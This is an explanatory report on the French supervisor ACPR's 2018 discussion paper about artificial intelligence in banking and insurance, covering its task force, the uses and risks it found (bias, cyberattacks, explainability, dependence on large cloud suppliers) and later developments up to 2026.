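# The ACPR's 2018 discussion paper on artificial intelligence in the financial sector

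## How the French supervisor came to write about AI in 2018

On 20 December 2018 the Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution (ACPR), which supervises banks and insurers in France, published a discussion paper on artificial intelligence (AI) in finance. Its English title is "Artificial intelligence: challenges for the financial sector". Olivier Fliche and Su Yang wrote it while working in the ACPR's Fintech-Innovation hub, a small team that deals with new technology and new firms. *Intelligence artificielle* (Fliche and Yang, 2018) described what French firms were doing with AI, set out the risks and put 19 questions to the industry. The paper came out of most of a year's work with the firms, and its reliability depends on how that work went.

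### The ACPR and its hub

France created the ACPR in 2010, after the financial crisis, by merging the bodies that licensed banks and insurers with the bodies that supervised them. A law of July 2013 gave the authority its present name and made it responsible for "resolution", which means dealing with a failing bank at as little public cost as possible. The ACPR describes its remit as overseeing the soundness of individual firms and the stability of the financial system, protecting customers, and enforcing the rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism (AML-CFT). It can impose sanctions. The central bank, the Banque de France, provides it with resources, and the bank's governor is also the ACPR's president. Since 2014 the ACPR has supervised banks within the euro area's common system of supervision. A separate authority, the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), oversees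 financial markets.

This broad remit explains much of the 2018 paper's range. For example, a program that decides who gets a loan concerns the ACPR both because bad loans can weaken the bank and because the bank must treat its customers fairly.

The ACPR opened its Fintech-Innovation hub on 1 June 2016 and announced it five days later. The hub reported directly to the authority's Secretary General. Its main job was to receive financial start-ups and guide them towards the right licence. It was also to study how new technology affected banking, insurance and payments, and to recommend changes to the rules or to supervisory practice. The hub and the AMF ran the Fintech Forum, where the authorities and the industry discussed regulation.

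In June 2017 the ACPR reported that the hub was growing from three people to five, with a network of 18 specialists elsewhere in the authority, which had 1,046 staff. The hub had met 133 innovative firms in its first year, and 42% of the projects they brought were in payments and online banking. AI was not among the project categories, and the hub had chosen blockchain and "regtech", technology that helps firms comply with rules, as its subjects for the following year. By December 2018 the ACPR's page *The Fintech-Innovation Unit* put AI first among the technologies the hub studied.

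### The surveys of 2017

In the second half of 2017 the ACPR sent about a hundred open questions on digital change to six banks and eleven insurers. The banks were BNP Paribas, BPCE, Crédit Agricole, Crédit Mutuel, La Banque Postale and Société Générale. The insurers included AXA, Allianz, CNP and Groupama. On 20 March 2018 the ACPR published the findings, which covered AI among many other subjects, including smartphones, cloud computing and blockchain.

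Beaudemoulin, Bienvenu and Warzee (2018), in *Étude sur la révolution numérique dans le secteur bancaire français*, found that banks were investing more in new algorithms than in any other area of innovation. The great majority of the banks' experiments, however, used algorithms whose settings the bank chose and controlled. Banks were only at the exploratory stage with programs that learn, whose settings depend on the program's experience. The authors expected these programs to raise serious problems of auditability (whether anyone could check the algorithm) and explainability (whether anyone could say how it works in general and why it gave a particular result).

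The ACPR's *La révolution numérique dans les banques et les assurances françaises*, a brochure summarising both surveys, states the same worry more plainly. It says that the settings of algorithms still seemed to be under control, but that growing sophistication could turn the algorithms into a "black box" and let unethical biases emerge. A footnote adds that the ACPR had just launched a group on AI in finance.

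### The task force

François Villeroy de Galhau, governor of the Banque de France and president of the ACPR, had announced that group on 30 January 2018 at the Paris Fintech Forum, an industry conference. It started in March. In April 2018 the ACPR explained that it wanted the group because data and computing power were growing exponentially, and because finance was a natural field for AI, since financial firms had always analysed data to anticipate risk. It added that algorithms can run repeatedly, for long periods and on a vast scale, so their effects might reach the whole financial system. The ACPR was also concerned about customer protection.

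The ACPR gave the task force five jobs:

1. to map the current and potential uses of AI in finance, by type of AI;
2. to assess the opportunities and the risks, including the risk of not adopting the technology;
3. to identify the obstacles, regulatory ones in particular, that firms met when they used or tested AI;
4. to measure how far existing rules already covered the risks;
5. to judge whether further rules were necessary, either to cover the risks or to let firms deploy AI safely.

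A report was due before the end of the year.

More than 30 institutions took part, by the count that the ACPR gave in January 2019. They included large banks and insurers, the French federations of both industries, and young firms such as the online lender Younited Credit and the investment service Nalo. Several public authorities sat with them, each with its own stake in the subject:

- The AMF regulates financial markets, and works with the ACPR on firms that offer investment services.
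- The Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL) enforces data protection law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, while the task force was at work.
- Tracfin is the French financial intelligence unit. Banks and insurers send it their reports of suspicious transactions.
- The Treasury, a directorate of the finance ministry, prepares financial legislation.

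The Banque de France also sent five people. Fliche and Yang attended for the ACPR, along with Pierre Bienvenu and Didier Warzee, two of the three people who wrote the 2017 surveys.

The hub drew up three themed questionnaires, which the members answered. The task force met four times in person. The hub also heard from outsiders, including the consultancy Deloitte, the University of Strasbourg, Microsoft, and start-ups such as DreamQuark and Zelros that sold AI to financial firms. The paper later discusses French finance's dependence on a few large technology suppliers, Microsoft among them.

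Other supervisors were working on the same subject. In July 2018, Germany's BaFin published a report on big data and AI, which Fliche and Yang cite. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued principles for the use of AI in finance that November. The ACPR was in touch with both, and with the British and Italian authorities. It presented its work alongside BaFin's at a meeting of supervisors from across the European Union.

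Under the April 2018 notice, the task force was to write the report itself, but two members of the hub's staff wrote and signed it, drawing on the task force's answers and on discussions elsewhere. The banks and insurers supplied information and opinions, but the conclusions are the ACPR's.

### What counted as AI

Fliche and Yang observed that definitions of AI range from the imitation of human mental functions to a machine's ability to reach goals by itself. They allowed that the term could cover any technology that imitates human functioning autonomously, but for their paper they narrowed it to programs that can at least learn on their own. AI in the 2018 paper therefore means machine learning, in which programs find relations in data and use them to build predictive models.

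Fraud detection illustrates the difference. A conventional program checks for warning signs that a specialist has written down, such as a large payment to a new account abroad. A machine learning program analyses many past transactions, some of them known frauds, to find which combinations of features tend to go with fraud. It then applies the resulting model to new payments. Nobody writes the model's rules by hand, and they may combine more features than a person could easily follow.

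Fliche and Yang said they required a capacity to learn because recent technical progress in AI lay mainly in machine learning. The banking survey suggests another reason, which is that a bank can normally state and explain the settings it chose for an algorithm, but when the settings come from data, it has to find other ways to check the program and account for its results. Much of the paper's third part deals with this difficulty.

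The definition covers deep learning, the branch of machine learning that works best on images, speech and other unstructured data, as well as the much simpler statistical methods that made up most of what French firms were using. It mostly leaves out robotic process automation, software that carries out repetitive office tasks such as entering text or collecting data from websites. Fliche and Yang acknowledged that such tools can raise productivity and free staff for more interesting work, and that some people regard them as rudimentary AI. But they thought the term "AI" had come to refer to far more complex processes, and they did not discuss these tools in detail.

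Defining AI was easier than deciding which of a bank's systems met the definition. Beaudemoulin and colleagues had already said that the term could lose its meaning if applied to algorithms whose settings the bank knew and controlled. Some respondents to the 2019 consultation disputed the definition.

### Structure and legal status

The paper has three parts. The first defines AI and explains its growth in finance, which Fliche and Yang attribute to more plentiful data, better computing equipment and advances in machine learning. It also covers the move to cloud computing, the renting of storage and processing power from outside suppliers. The second describes the uses of AI, from customer service to fighting fraud, and then the risks. The third, on supervision, discusses how firms should govern and explain their algorithms, how AI might reshape the market, and what skills and cooperation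 the authorities would need. Annexes give a short history of AI, a glossary and the questionnaire.

Six of the 19 questions concern the description of AI in finance, starting with whether respondents accept the definition. The other 13 deal with supervision. Fliche and Yang asked, for example, which definition of explainability would be most useful in practice, and whether any methods for achieving it already worked. They asked whether firms could hand over their internal checks to algorithms at level 1 (checks by operating staff), level 2 (checks by dedicated control staff) or even level 3 (independent periodic audit). They also asked whether supervisors should encourage firms to pool technical resources.

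The task force was to identify regulatory obstacles and judge whether new rules were necessary, and parts of this mandate reappear in the discussion paper as questions. Respondents were asked whether financial regulation was blocking any business model that uses AI (question 7) and whether the ACPR should clarify or illustrate existing principles (question 14). After most of a year of work, the task force evidently did not think it could settle either point alone.

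The discussion paper imposed no duties on banks or insurers, and the ACPR could not punish a firm for ignoring it. The existing rules on internal control, customer protection, personal data and AML-CFT still applied to firms' algorithms. The ACPR's summary of *Artificial intelligence* describes the paper as "a first diagnosis of the situation", offered for consultation. According to the press release, the ACPR's *Artificial intelligence* (2018), the consultation was open to anyone interested in the subject. It ran to the end of February 2019, though the release misprints the year as 2018. The ACPR meant to use the answers to set its own AI strategy, in line with work at European level.

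### How much the evidence can support

Most of what the paper reports about the use of AI comes from firms describing their own projects to the authority that supervises them and can sanction them. These firms have some reason to keep quiet about models whose compliance they doubt, and some reason to look modern and in control. A similar problem affected the 2017 surveys, because some banks were deliberately discreet about their digital projects and others deliberately outgoing, which made their efforts hard to compare. The task force drew on largely the same firms, including all six banks and eight of the eleven insurers from the surveys.

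These were mostly big companies. The insurance survey, *Étude sur la révolution numérique dans le secteur français de l'assurance* (2018), notes that its answers came mainly from large insurers and questions whether smaller ones could find the means to keep up. The task force added fintechs but still included few small traditional insurers or local banks. No consumer association is among the named members and contributors, so the discussion paper's treatment of harm to customers reflects the views of firms and public authorities.

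Fliche and Yang give almost no numbers. They write that "some" institutions do a thing, or that a kind of tool "seems" mature, but they don't say how many firms had a given use in operation, were testing it or only had plans for it. The closest they come is a footnote with figures from the ACPR's earlier study of digital change, which found that up to 30% of projects in financial institutions were designed mainly around AI and that more than half of the projects under development used it. Most of the algorithms that banks were testing in 2017 did not learn, so these percentages probably include programs that the 2018 definition excludes. The paper is good evidence that a given use existed somewhere in French finance, and of roughly how far along it was, but not of how common it was or how well it worked.

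In a few places the paper draws on sources other than the task force's answers. Through its supervisory work, the ACPR had seen firms use machine learning in internal models, the risk models that a firm uses, with the supervisor's approval, to calculate how much capital it must hold. Established firms had barely begun to use payment data commercially, but the hub's interviews outside the task force turned up many fintech projects centred on it.

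## The uses of AI the paper found, and the risks of bias and cyberattack

In 2018 French banks and insurers used machine learning mainly to process text and catch fraud. Fliche and Yang found it much less often in decisions that directly affect a customer, such as whether to grant a loan. Banks seemed to be ahead of insurers. Investment banks and asset managers had relied on algorithms since the 2000s, before machine learning tools came into use.

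Firms used deep learning in only a few areas, including translation and chatbots. Some also counted simpler learning methods as AI, and so claimed that AI was already present in most financial activities.

### From email sorting to credit scoring

Firms most often reported using chatbots, voice assistants and email analysers, which served both staff and customers. Email analysers could detect a customer's mood, the urgency of the request and sometimes its subject, which helped advisers sort their messages. Chatbots answered repetitive questions.

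Programs that recognise, analyse and validate customers' documents were generally mature too, and many firms had built them into their checks against forgery and money laundering. Most insurers seemed to buy tools from technology suppliers to detect forged documents and organised fraud in claims. Insurers also compared the details in new contracts with information from the web, so that they could cancel a fraudulent policy while the cover was still provisional. A few were close to using programs on a large scale to trace the beneficiaries of unclaimed life insurance.

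Other uses were still in development or on trial. Payment firms' projects to detect fraudulent transactions in real time ranged from early development to the start of industrial use. Some institutions were testing programs that help compliance staff with suspicious-transaction reports by detecting faint signals in past transactions. Firms already used AI in customer identity checks, but an expert always made the final analysis. Most firms preferred to build compliance tools themselves, partly because of concerns about data and legal liability. Firms were also testing programs that warn of market risks, and some were about to go into production. Portfolio management on behalf of clients was still at the testing stage.

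Credit scoring was among the rarer uses, although it suits machine learning well. A traditional score relies on limited financial data, mostly the applicant's banking history. A machine learning model can add outside information, such as data from utilities and other companies that bill households regularly. Fliche and Yang expected that this could make scores more accurate and let lenders score people with little or no banking history. They thought lenders would use it first for consumer credit, because those customers care most about a quick answer. Some institutions said they already scored borrowers with AI. Others had finished developing a model but were still making it easier to understand and explain, to be sure it complied with the rules.

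Insurers had similar plans for pricing, where AI could divide customers into finer risk groups. Some had bought outside software for this and others were writing their own. More distant uses were scores that follow a policyholder through life events, and car insurance priced by driving behaviour and weather.

### Machine learning in insurers' internal models

The ACPR found through its supervisory work that insurers had put machine learning into their internal models because classical actuarial methods could not handle large datasets with many variables. An error in such a model can leave an insurer with too little capital. The ACPR therefore focused particularly on how insurers validated the results and on the add-on, an extra amount that allows for any significant error the method introduces.

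Life insurers also used decision trees, which reach a result through a series of questions. A life insurer must estimate what it will owe policyholders over many years, and the amount depends partly on decisions its managers have not yet made, such as how much investment income to pass on. The tree predicts those decisions from the state of the economy and the insurer's finances. The ACPR looked at whether a tree reproduced the managers' past decisions, and whether the behaviour it predicted in extreme scenarios was plausible and prudent.

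Examining extreme scenarios matters because a model with too many parameters can fit past data closely and still fail in new conditions. To limit that risk, the ACPR recommended simple, robust algorithms. Simple algorithms are also easier for an insurer's board to understand, which the ACPR wanted because Solvency II, the European Union's prudential rules for insurers, requires the board or an equivalent body to approve them.

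This finding is some of the paper's firmest evidence because the ACPR saw the models itself. It also qualifies the paper's summary, where Fliche and Yang wrote that AI was often still little developed in the processes a supervisor would consider most sensitive. Calculating required capital is one of those processes.

### The forecasts and the later surveys

Fliche and Yang put dates on two forecasts. The first concerned activities that strongly affect customers, such as credit scoring, advice, sign-up procedures and automatic replies. Firms seemed to use very little AI in these activities, and Fliche and Yang did not expect that to change before 2020. The paper came out in late December 2018, so the forecast covered little more than a year.

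It is hard to reconcile with other parts of the paper. A few pages later, the paper reports that some lenders said they already used AI for credit scoring, and it describes chatbots, which presumably send automatic replies, as widely deployed. It also states that some firms already had AI recommending investment strategies to clients. That last example is weaker than it looks, because the programs described mostly split up buy and sell orders to keep costs and market impact low, which is quite different from advising a saver.

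The lenders' description of their AI use is harder to reconcile with the forecast. They may have used the term "AI" loosely, since Beaudemoulin and colleagues had found a year earlier that most of the algorithms banks were testing did not learn. But if the description was accurate, the forecast was already wrong if it was meant to cover every firm. The forecast may still have been right that such uses would not be common before 2020, but the ACPR did not survey the industry again until 2021.

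That year the ACPR sent about fifty open questions to eight banks and twelve insurers, and interviewed each of them. According to its *La transformation numérique dans le secteur bancaire français* (2022), banks had in many places replaced prototypes with working tools that improved customer relations, identified risks and helped with AML-CFT. In an article on both surveys, the ACPR (2022) listed automated advice, one of the high-impact uses, among the tools that firms were already adopting by 2021.

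In a November 2025 resolution, summarised in the European Parliament's *Impact de l'intelligence artificielle sur le secteur financier* (2025), members noted that the use of AI to assess people's creditworthiness was widespread and growing across the European Union. The AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, treats this use as high-risk.

The second forecast was about insurance claims. According to the paper, insurers generally accepted that AI would do part of the work of estimating damage, traditionally done by human experts, within three to five years (between the end of 2021 and the end of 2023). The paper cited the example of China, where Alibaba customers could send photographs of an accident through an app and receive payment very quickly.

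It is unclear whether French insurers met this timetable. The twelve insurers in the ACPR's *Digital transformation in the French insurance sector* (2022) named data and AI as the most promising technologies, but thought personalised pricing and the fight against fraud were most likely to benefit. In *Mettre en œuvre une surveillance efficace de l'IA dans le secteur financier* (November 2025), Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the Banque de France and chairman-designate of the ACPR, still described the automated analysis of photographs as a possible source of productivity gains. He was discussing administrative work in general, so this is only weak evidence that progress had been slow.

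In *A compass to guide us toward intelligent AI supervision*, a speech given in Lisbon in October, Beau (2025) said that a recent ACPR survey found that nearly all banks and insurers in France were using AI systems. He did not describe the sample or give a percentage. The ACPR's *Rapport annuel 2025* describes what is probably the same survey, which covered nine banking institutions and 35 insurers and asked about current and planned uses, including generative AI.

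At the end of 2025 the ACPR counted 653 institutions in the banking sector and 628 insurers and reinsurers. If this was the survey Beau meant, "nearly all" refers to 44 of them. French banking is concentrated, so nine large groups could account for most of the country's customers. But the survey, like the 2018 paper, is weak evidence about small mutual insurers or specialised lenders.

The AMF's *L'usage de l'IA par les acteurs des marchés financiers en France* (2026) covers financial markets and is based on questionnaires that the AMF ran with its European counterpart, ESMA. When it announced the results, the AMF said that 90% of respondents used AI or planned to do so very soon. That figure includes plans, so the share already using AI could be a good deal lower.

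### Bias in the data and in combinations of data

The uses of AI that spread after 2018 include those where bias can do the most harm. Fliche and Yang started with data quality. A firm has to check that its sources are sound and that the data are relevant to the purpose and represent the people concerned, because a model may exclude groups that are poorly represented. Bias can harm customers through discrimination or unsuitable advice, and it can also harm the firm.

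The paper distinguished two ways in which bias gets into a model. The simpler is through a single variable, such as gender, which may lead the model to treat men and women differently. Anyone who reads the list of variables can see this danger. Bias can also come from a combination of variables that do not look discriminatory individually. For example, a person's occupation, working hours and purchases may together indicate gender fairly well, so removing gender from the model would change little.

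To find this hidden bias, Fliche and Yang proposed having someone who knows the business examine the results. To check for discrimination, the firm would compare them with the results it would get from openly discriminatory variables. A lender could, for instance, build one model without gender and another with it. If both refuse nearly the same people, and women fare worse in both, the other variables are probably standing in for gender. But the lender must then hold the information it is trying not to use, while data protection law pushes it to collect less.

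The paper gives an example of how an algorithm can make inequality worse. A model that uses a loan applicant's département, an administrative area of France, may work against everyone who lives in a poor one. Refusing them loans can then deepen the poverty that led to the refusals.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 people in each of two départements apply for a loan. In the first, 90 would repay, and in the second, 75 would. The lender accepts applicants only from départements where more than 80% repay, so it lends to everyone in the first and nobody in the second. It never learns that 75 of the people it turned away would have repaid, because it made no loans to them. When it next updates the model, its new data show a repayment rate of 90% and no evidence against the rule.

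The rule may even be profitable. If a default costs the lender four times what it earns on a repaid loan, it breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay, which would justify the 80% threshold. Counting the profit on one repaid loan as one unit, lending to 100 applicants in the second département, of whom 75 would repay, would earn 75 units and lose 100. Commercial pressure alone will therefore not correct the rule unless the lender can identify the 75 who would repay. The outside data that attracted lenders to machine learning might help it do so, but might also reveal where applicants live and so lead a model to apply the old rule indirectly.

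Models that predict from past behaviour work less well for young customers, who have little history, so the firm has to find other variables that explain risk. Fliche and Yang thought that some of these effects could become a serious financial inclusion problem.

The paper also described the "filter bubble", in which a program keeps offering the same products to people with similar profiles. Customers never see an unusual offer and cannot tell why. Here the likely harm is poor advice, but the gap in the data resembles the lender's, since a firm that never offers a product to a group cannot find out whether the group wanted it.

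According to the paper, finding and removing bias ultimately depended on the rigour of data scientists, who were not always trained to look for it. Some firms had begun to provide that training. The consultation asked respondents whether they agreed with this analysis.

The ACPR's view has changed little since. Beau wrote in 2025 that models can reinforce the biases in their data, and that banning certain protected variables is not enough to make an algorithm harmless. He added that lenders and insurers normally sort customers into groups to manage risk and compete for business, so a supervisor cannot treat every difference between groups as a fault. The worked example shows the same difficulty. The supervisor has to decide which differences are unfair, and the 2018 paper offered no test for that.

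### Cyber risk

Fliche and Yang held that AI created no new security flaws but could make existing ones worse in three ways.

AI creates more points of attack because automation adds connections between computer systems, and each connection is a possible weakness. Firms that run AI in the cloud also constantly exchange data with a supplier, which gives criminals more opportunities, even though the large suppliers maintain a very high level of security. A few respondents to the consultation wanted more emphasis on cloud security, according to the ACPR (2019).

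Criminals can also attack the algorithm itself. They may feed it falsified data to distort its results, which the paper described as one of the most frequent attacks, or slightly alter an image so that a recognition program misreads it. The paper cited a press report about a Google system that mistook a turtle for a rifle. Such an error could cost an insurer money if it pays claims based on photographs.

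The paper gave most weight to the third danger, that AI makes criminals more effective. AI could make attacks cheaper, open them to people with less skill, and make them more personal, for example through fraudulent messages written for one recipient or imitations of a familiar voice.

The paper's claim about new flaws does not fit well with its account of attacks on algorithms. It describes these attacks as new, and it says that regular exchanges with a software supplier can give rise to new flaws. The claim can be defended if "flaw" means a broad category, because any computer system can go wrong when someone gives it false data. But a conventional program that follows written rules has no training data to corrupt, so a bank that adopts machine learning takes on a new weakness.

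Beau took a different view in 2025. He expected AI to be a major amplifier of cyber risk, partly because it is a new area of vulnerability but mainly because it makes attackers more dangerous, a point the 2018 paper also makes.

AI also helps defend against cyberattacks, and in 2018 banks in particular were increasingly using it for this. Security data are largely automatic records of connections and activity, which are very hard for people to read but suit machine-learning programs. These programs could look for weaknesses before an attack and help developers write safer code. During an attack they could pick out unusual behaviour, including in payments, and catch a virus before it spread through the firm's network. They adapted in real time, without waiting for the manufacturer's update. Firms were also experimenting with tools to trace the source of an attack. Fliche and Yang thought AI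 might narrow the gap between large and small firms, because cloud services often came with good protection that a small firm could not have built. By 2021 the banks in the ACPR survey recognised that AI could help them detect attacks better and deal with suspicious content faster, though security remained one of their main worries.

In 2025, the first year of the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, firms notified the ACPR of nearly 200 major computer incidents. About 15% were malicious, and 60% involved an outside IT supplier. These figures do not isolate the role of AI.

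Supervisors nevertheless became more concerned in 2026. In July, the European Central Bank gave the euro area's largest banks until the end of October to explain how they were strengthening their cyber defences against AI, Euronews reported in *La BCE demande aux grandes banques européennes de se préparer aux cybermenaces* (2026).

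## The supervisor's concerns: explaining algorithms and depending on a few suppliers

A supervisor usually controls a decision by setting rules for it in advance and checking the records afterwards. Fliche and Yang argued in the third part of their paper that AI makes both methods harder to apply, because it automates decisions people used to make and tailors once-standard decisions to individuals. They also considered what would happen if most of the programs came from a few large suppliers.

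The difficulty depends on what the algorithm is used for. A chatbot that handles complaints has to follow the ordinary rules on complaints, which are much the same across finance. A program that selects and prices risks must satisfy prudential, customer protection and data protection rules, and sometimes rules against money laundering and terrorist financing.

### Building the rules into the design

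"Privacy by design" is a GDPR principle that requires firms to build data protection into a system from the start of its design. Fliche and Yang thought the principle too narrow for finance and proposed extending it to three other aims: prudential soundness, customer protection and AML-CFT. A firm would list every objective that its internal policy sets under the rules in these areas, and its designers would account for each one. Fliche and Yang did not say how designers should choose between objectives that conflict, as data protection and the search for bias can.

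The ACPR's discussion paper concluded that the aims of the existing rules did not need to change, but said AI could disrupt some of the conventions for applying them. Its main example was a credit model that changes its own default probabilities. A bank with an approved internal model holds capital based partly on the probability of default the model gives each borrower. The supervisor validates the model, and the bank follows an agreed policy to change it.

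A model that learns continuously might revise the probabilities of default every month. After several years with few defaults, it would probably lower them, and the bank would need less capital even though nobody had decided on a change. The supervisor may have to conduct a review each month if every revision counts as a change to the model. If none does, the model in use may after a few years have little in common with the one the supervisor approved. The bank can freeze the probabilities between approvals, but it then loses some of the benefit of continuous learning. Fliche and Yang described this difficulty in applying the rules but did not propose a solution.

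The discussion paper also mentions the line between product governance and advice. When a firm designs a product, it normally decides what kind of customer the product suits, and an adviser later checks whether it suits a particular person. A program that tailors the product to each customer does both at once.

Some members of the task force wanted a code of conduct, or even of ethics, for banks and insurers, with practical examples. Others thought a code would be premature because the industry had too little experience of AI. Fliche and Yang partly agreed with the second group, since early standards might block useful applications. But they wanted practical work on governance to proceed as the technology developed, guided by regulatory aims that don't depend on any particular technique.

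### Four checks on reliability

Checking an algorithm starts with its data. The firms said they made little use of public personal data from outside and almost none from social networks. They preferred outside sources they considered reliable, such as the French statistics office INSEE. They also tested samples for quality and asked customers to keep their details up to date.

Firms then have to check that the algorithm uses the data properly. They were considering four methods:

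- Experts review the variables and remove any that are useless or likely to introduce bias.
- The firm runs a safer, more traditional process in parallel on part of the test data and compares the results.
- The firm regularly runs the algorithm on a benchmark dataset, to see whether its results are still relevant and free of discrimination.
- Software measures "concept drift", a change over time in the relationship that the algorithm has learned, for example between income and default.

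None of these methods is enough alone. Experts can judge a list of variables but may miss a harmful combination of them. A parallel process shows where the old and new methods disagree, but not which is wrong, since the firm presumably adopted the new one expecting different and better answers. Because a benchmark dataset stays the same, it is good for detecting changes in the algorithm but poor for detecting changes in the world. Drift tools can detect changes in the world, though for loans they have to wait until borrowers start to default.

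Fliche and Yang also suggested testing an algorithm's results on data it had not learned from, but acknowledged that someone still had to work out a method for such tests. In 2018 these proposals were mostly plans, and the paper gives no results for them.

### Explaining one refused loan

Explaining an algorithm involves connecting the statistics inside it to the aims the firm set for it. Customer protection law sometimes gives firms a separate reason to make their algorithms explainable. A lender must be able to show that it properly assessed the borrower's ability to repay, and an insurer must be able to show that its advice fitted the customer's needs. Sometimes the firm must also give the customer all or part of the reasoning behind the assessment or advice.

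Fliche and Yang wanted firms to be able to explain an algorithm at two levels. At the general level, the firm describes how the algorithm works and the criteria it follows. At the individual level, the firm gives the objective criteria and deciding factors that led to one result rather than another.

In an invented example, a woman applies for a €10,000 loan from a bank that refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 5%. The bank's model puts hers at 8%. At the general level, the bank would explain that the model uses income, existing debts, time in the current job and past missed payments, that heavy debts raise the estimate, and that the limit is 5%. An auditor needs to know this, but it doesn't tell the applicant why the bank turned her down.

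For the individual explanation, the bank changes her details one at a time and reruns the model. Repayments on other loans take 40% of her income, and she has been in her job for eight months. If repayments took 20% of her income, the estimate would fall to 4% and she would get the loan. If she had been in the job for five years with the same debts, it would fall only to 6%. Her debts are the deciding factor, because reducing them would have been enough to get the loan.

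It is harder to say how much of the estimate comes from her debts. Suppose changing both her debts and her job brings the estimate down to 3%. Reducing the debts then lowers the estimate by four points if the bank changes them first (from 8% to 4%), but by three if it changes the job first (from 6% to 3%). Each factor always counts for the same amount in a simple score that adds up points, but when a model combines factors, the answer depends on the method of explanation. It therefore matters which definition of explainability a supervisor adopts, and Fliche and Yang left that choice to the consultation.

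An explanation also applies to only one version of the model. If the woman complains six months later and the model has kept learning, the current version might put her at 4.5% and approve the loan. The bank could reconstruct the refusal only if it had kept the old version and the data it held about her then. Fliche and Yang raised the question of keeping past versions for a related reason, so that a firm or supervisor could judge how well an algorithm performed on a given date.

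### The limits of human review

Some firms planned to keep a person in the process to check that the algorithm's results made sense, especially when advising customers and in AML-CFT. Fliche and Yang considered this an understandable precaution while the techniques were new, but warned that it was no substitute for better explanations and tests.

A reviewer takes on more responsibility by overruling an algorithm than by approving its result, because a reviewer who shares the algorithm's mistake has an excuse and one who wrongly overrules it looks worse to whoever checks the work. The imbalance is larger in lending because only some mistakes leave evidence. If a loan officer overrules a refusal and the borrower defaults, the bank can trace the loss to the officer, but if the officer confirms the refusal of someone who would have repaid, nobody finds out. A bank can reduce the pressure to agree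 with the algorithm by auditing decisions that follow it as closely as those that overrule it.

Reviewers may catch obvious errors, and their corrections can help the algorithm learn, but they are much less likely to notice a small, systematic bias. If an officer reviews 20 applications a week, half of them from women, and the model approves 60% of the men and 55% of equally reliable women, the officer will see on average six approvals for men and five and a half for women. Nobody could detect that difference from a week's files, only from statistics on many decisions. Yet across 100,000 such applications, 2,500 fewer women would get a loan than if they were approved at the men's rate. This seems the best founded of the three reasons, because it applies however conscientious the reviewer is.

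A reviewer may also invent a justification unrelated to the algorithm's real grounds. An officer reviewing the refused application above might notice that the woman had been in her job for eight months and tell her that this was the reason. She might then wait four years, keep her debts and be refused again. Such explanations mislead the customer and make the results look sensible, which delays the discovery of faults in the algorithm. A good individual explanation would remove much of this danger if the officer read it before forming an opinion.

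Fliche and Yang based this argument on reasoning and cited no experiments. It applies mainly to a reviewer who sees the algorithm's answer first and has little other information. If an officer judged a sample of applications without seeing the algorithm's answers, the bank would have an independent comparison, although at greater cost.

### Internal control by algorithm

The French order of 3 November 2014 on internal control does not forbid banks to use AI for their checks, but its drafters assumed that people would carry them out at all three levels, from operating staff to independent auditors. Fliche and Yang thought it would be hard to exclude algorithms on principle, since algorithms can do some checks better and on a larger scale. They wanted firms to redraw their maps of risks and controls and decide which checks to reserve for people. Some operational checks would disappear, and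 new ones might appear in supervised learning, where people supply the correct answers from which a program learns. Firms would also have to account for the weaknesses of human review when designing each level of control.

The rule on independence shows why the wording needs more thought. Auditors are independent if they do not answer to the people they audit. Two programs do not report to each other, but they may share code, training data or a supplier, and so make the same mistakes. Three levels of control that each miss one faulty transaction in ten will together miss one in a thousand if their errors are unrelated, but may all miss the same one in ten if they rely on the same model.

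### A few large suppliers and many small firms

If many firms depend on one supplier, the same weakness can spread across a whole market. Fliche and Yang expected AI to increase that dependence because algorithms improve with data. Cloud companies that sold AI services could use their customers' data to improve their algorithms and so attract more customers, who would bring more data. Nearly all the financial firms already used a large technology supplier for something, and many were considering buying AI "as a service".

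The paper's market figures, now out of date, came from a February 2017 study by Synergy Group. In that study, Amazon Web Services had 40% of the world cloud market, and Microsoft, IBM and Google together had 23%. Alibaba was the only serious competitor from outside the United States. The figures covered all industries and were almost two years old when the ACPR published them.

Fliche and Yang feared high prices, one-sided contracts, limited access to some services and difficulty in auditing suppliers. They thought the greatest danger was that algorithms would become too sophisticated for anyone else to reproduce or even explain. French firms that fell behind might then buy foreign products, leaving European developers with fewer customers and even further behind.

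Limited access has since become a practical problem. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* reports that British banks had only restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the government's AI adviser called a wake-up call. The case shows that banks can lose a useful capability through a decision they have no part in.

Small specialised firms might multiply at the same time. This had already begun in payments, and Fliche and Yang thought fintechs would be quick to spot new services that AI made possible. The ACPR would then have to supervise firms of very different sizes that depended on one another. Regulators usually adapt the rules to small firms by creating a lighter licence, but Fliche and Yang warned that too many kinds of licence would make the rules hard to read and tempt firms to look for the easiest one.

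### Outsourcing rules and DORA

A bank that outsources an essential service remains responsible for it and must supervise the supplier. Fliche and Yang doubted that this arrangement would work for AI, because the supplier might be much larger than the bank and understand the technology far better. Essential services that might use AI included pricing, asset allocation, insurance claims and AML-CFT. One early adaptation they cited was the European Banking Authority's suggestion that banks might jointly audit a major cloud company. Supervisors also needed more expertise, and the paper cited the Monetary Authority of Singapore's recruitment and training programme as an example.

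The European Union has since given its authorities a way to deal with large suppliers directly, through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA sets common rules on technology risk, incident reports, testing and supplier contracts, and lets the three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets designate suppliers as critical. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that the authorities designated 19 in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A lead overseer can demand information from these companies, inspect them and make recommendations, and the companies can face financial penalties in certain circumstances.

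This answers part of the 2018 concern, since an authority can investigate when a single bank might lack the power to. But banks keep all their own duties, and two later articles suggest these are still hard to carry out. Liber (2026) observed in *Securing NIS2, DORA compliance in the cloud supply chain* that cloud customers often see little of their suppliers' security controls or the other companies those suppliers depend on. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that the list included some EU subsidiaries but that regulators' control over cloud companies could still be limited.

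DORA also doesn't yet cover companies that specialise in AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not among the 19. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that such developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining the framework, but there is no timetable. Business Quarter points out that a bank may also depend on a model developer without a contract with it, because software the bank bought from another company uses the developer's model.

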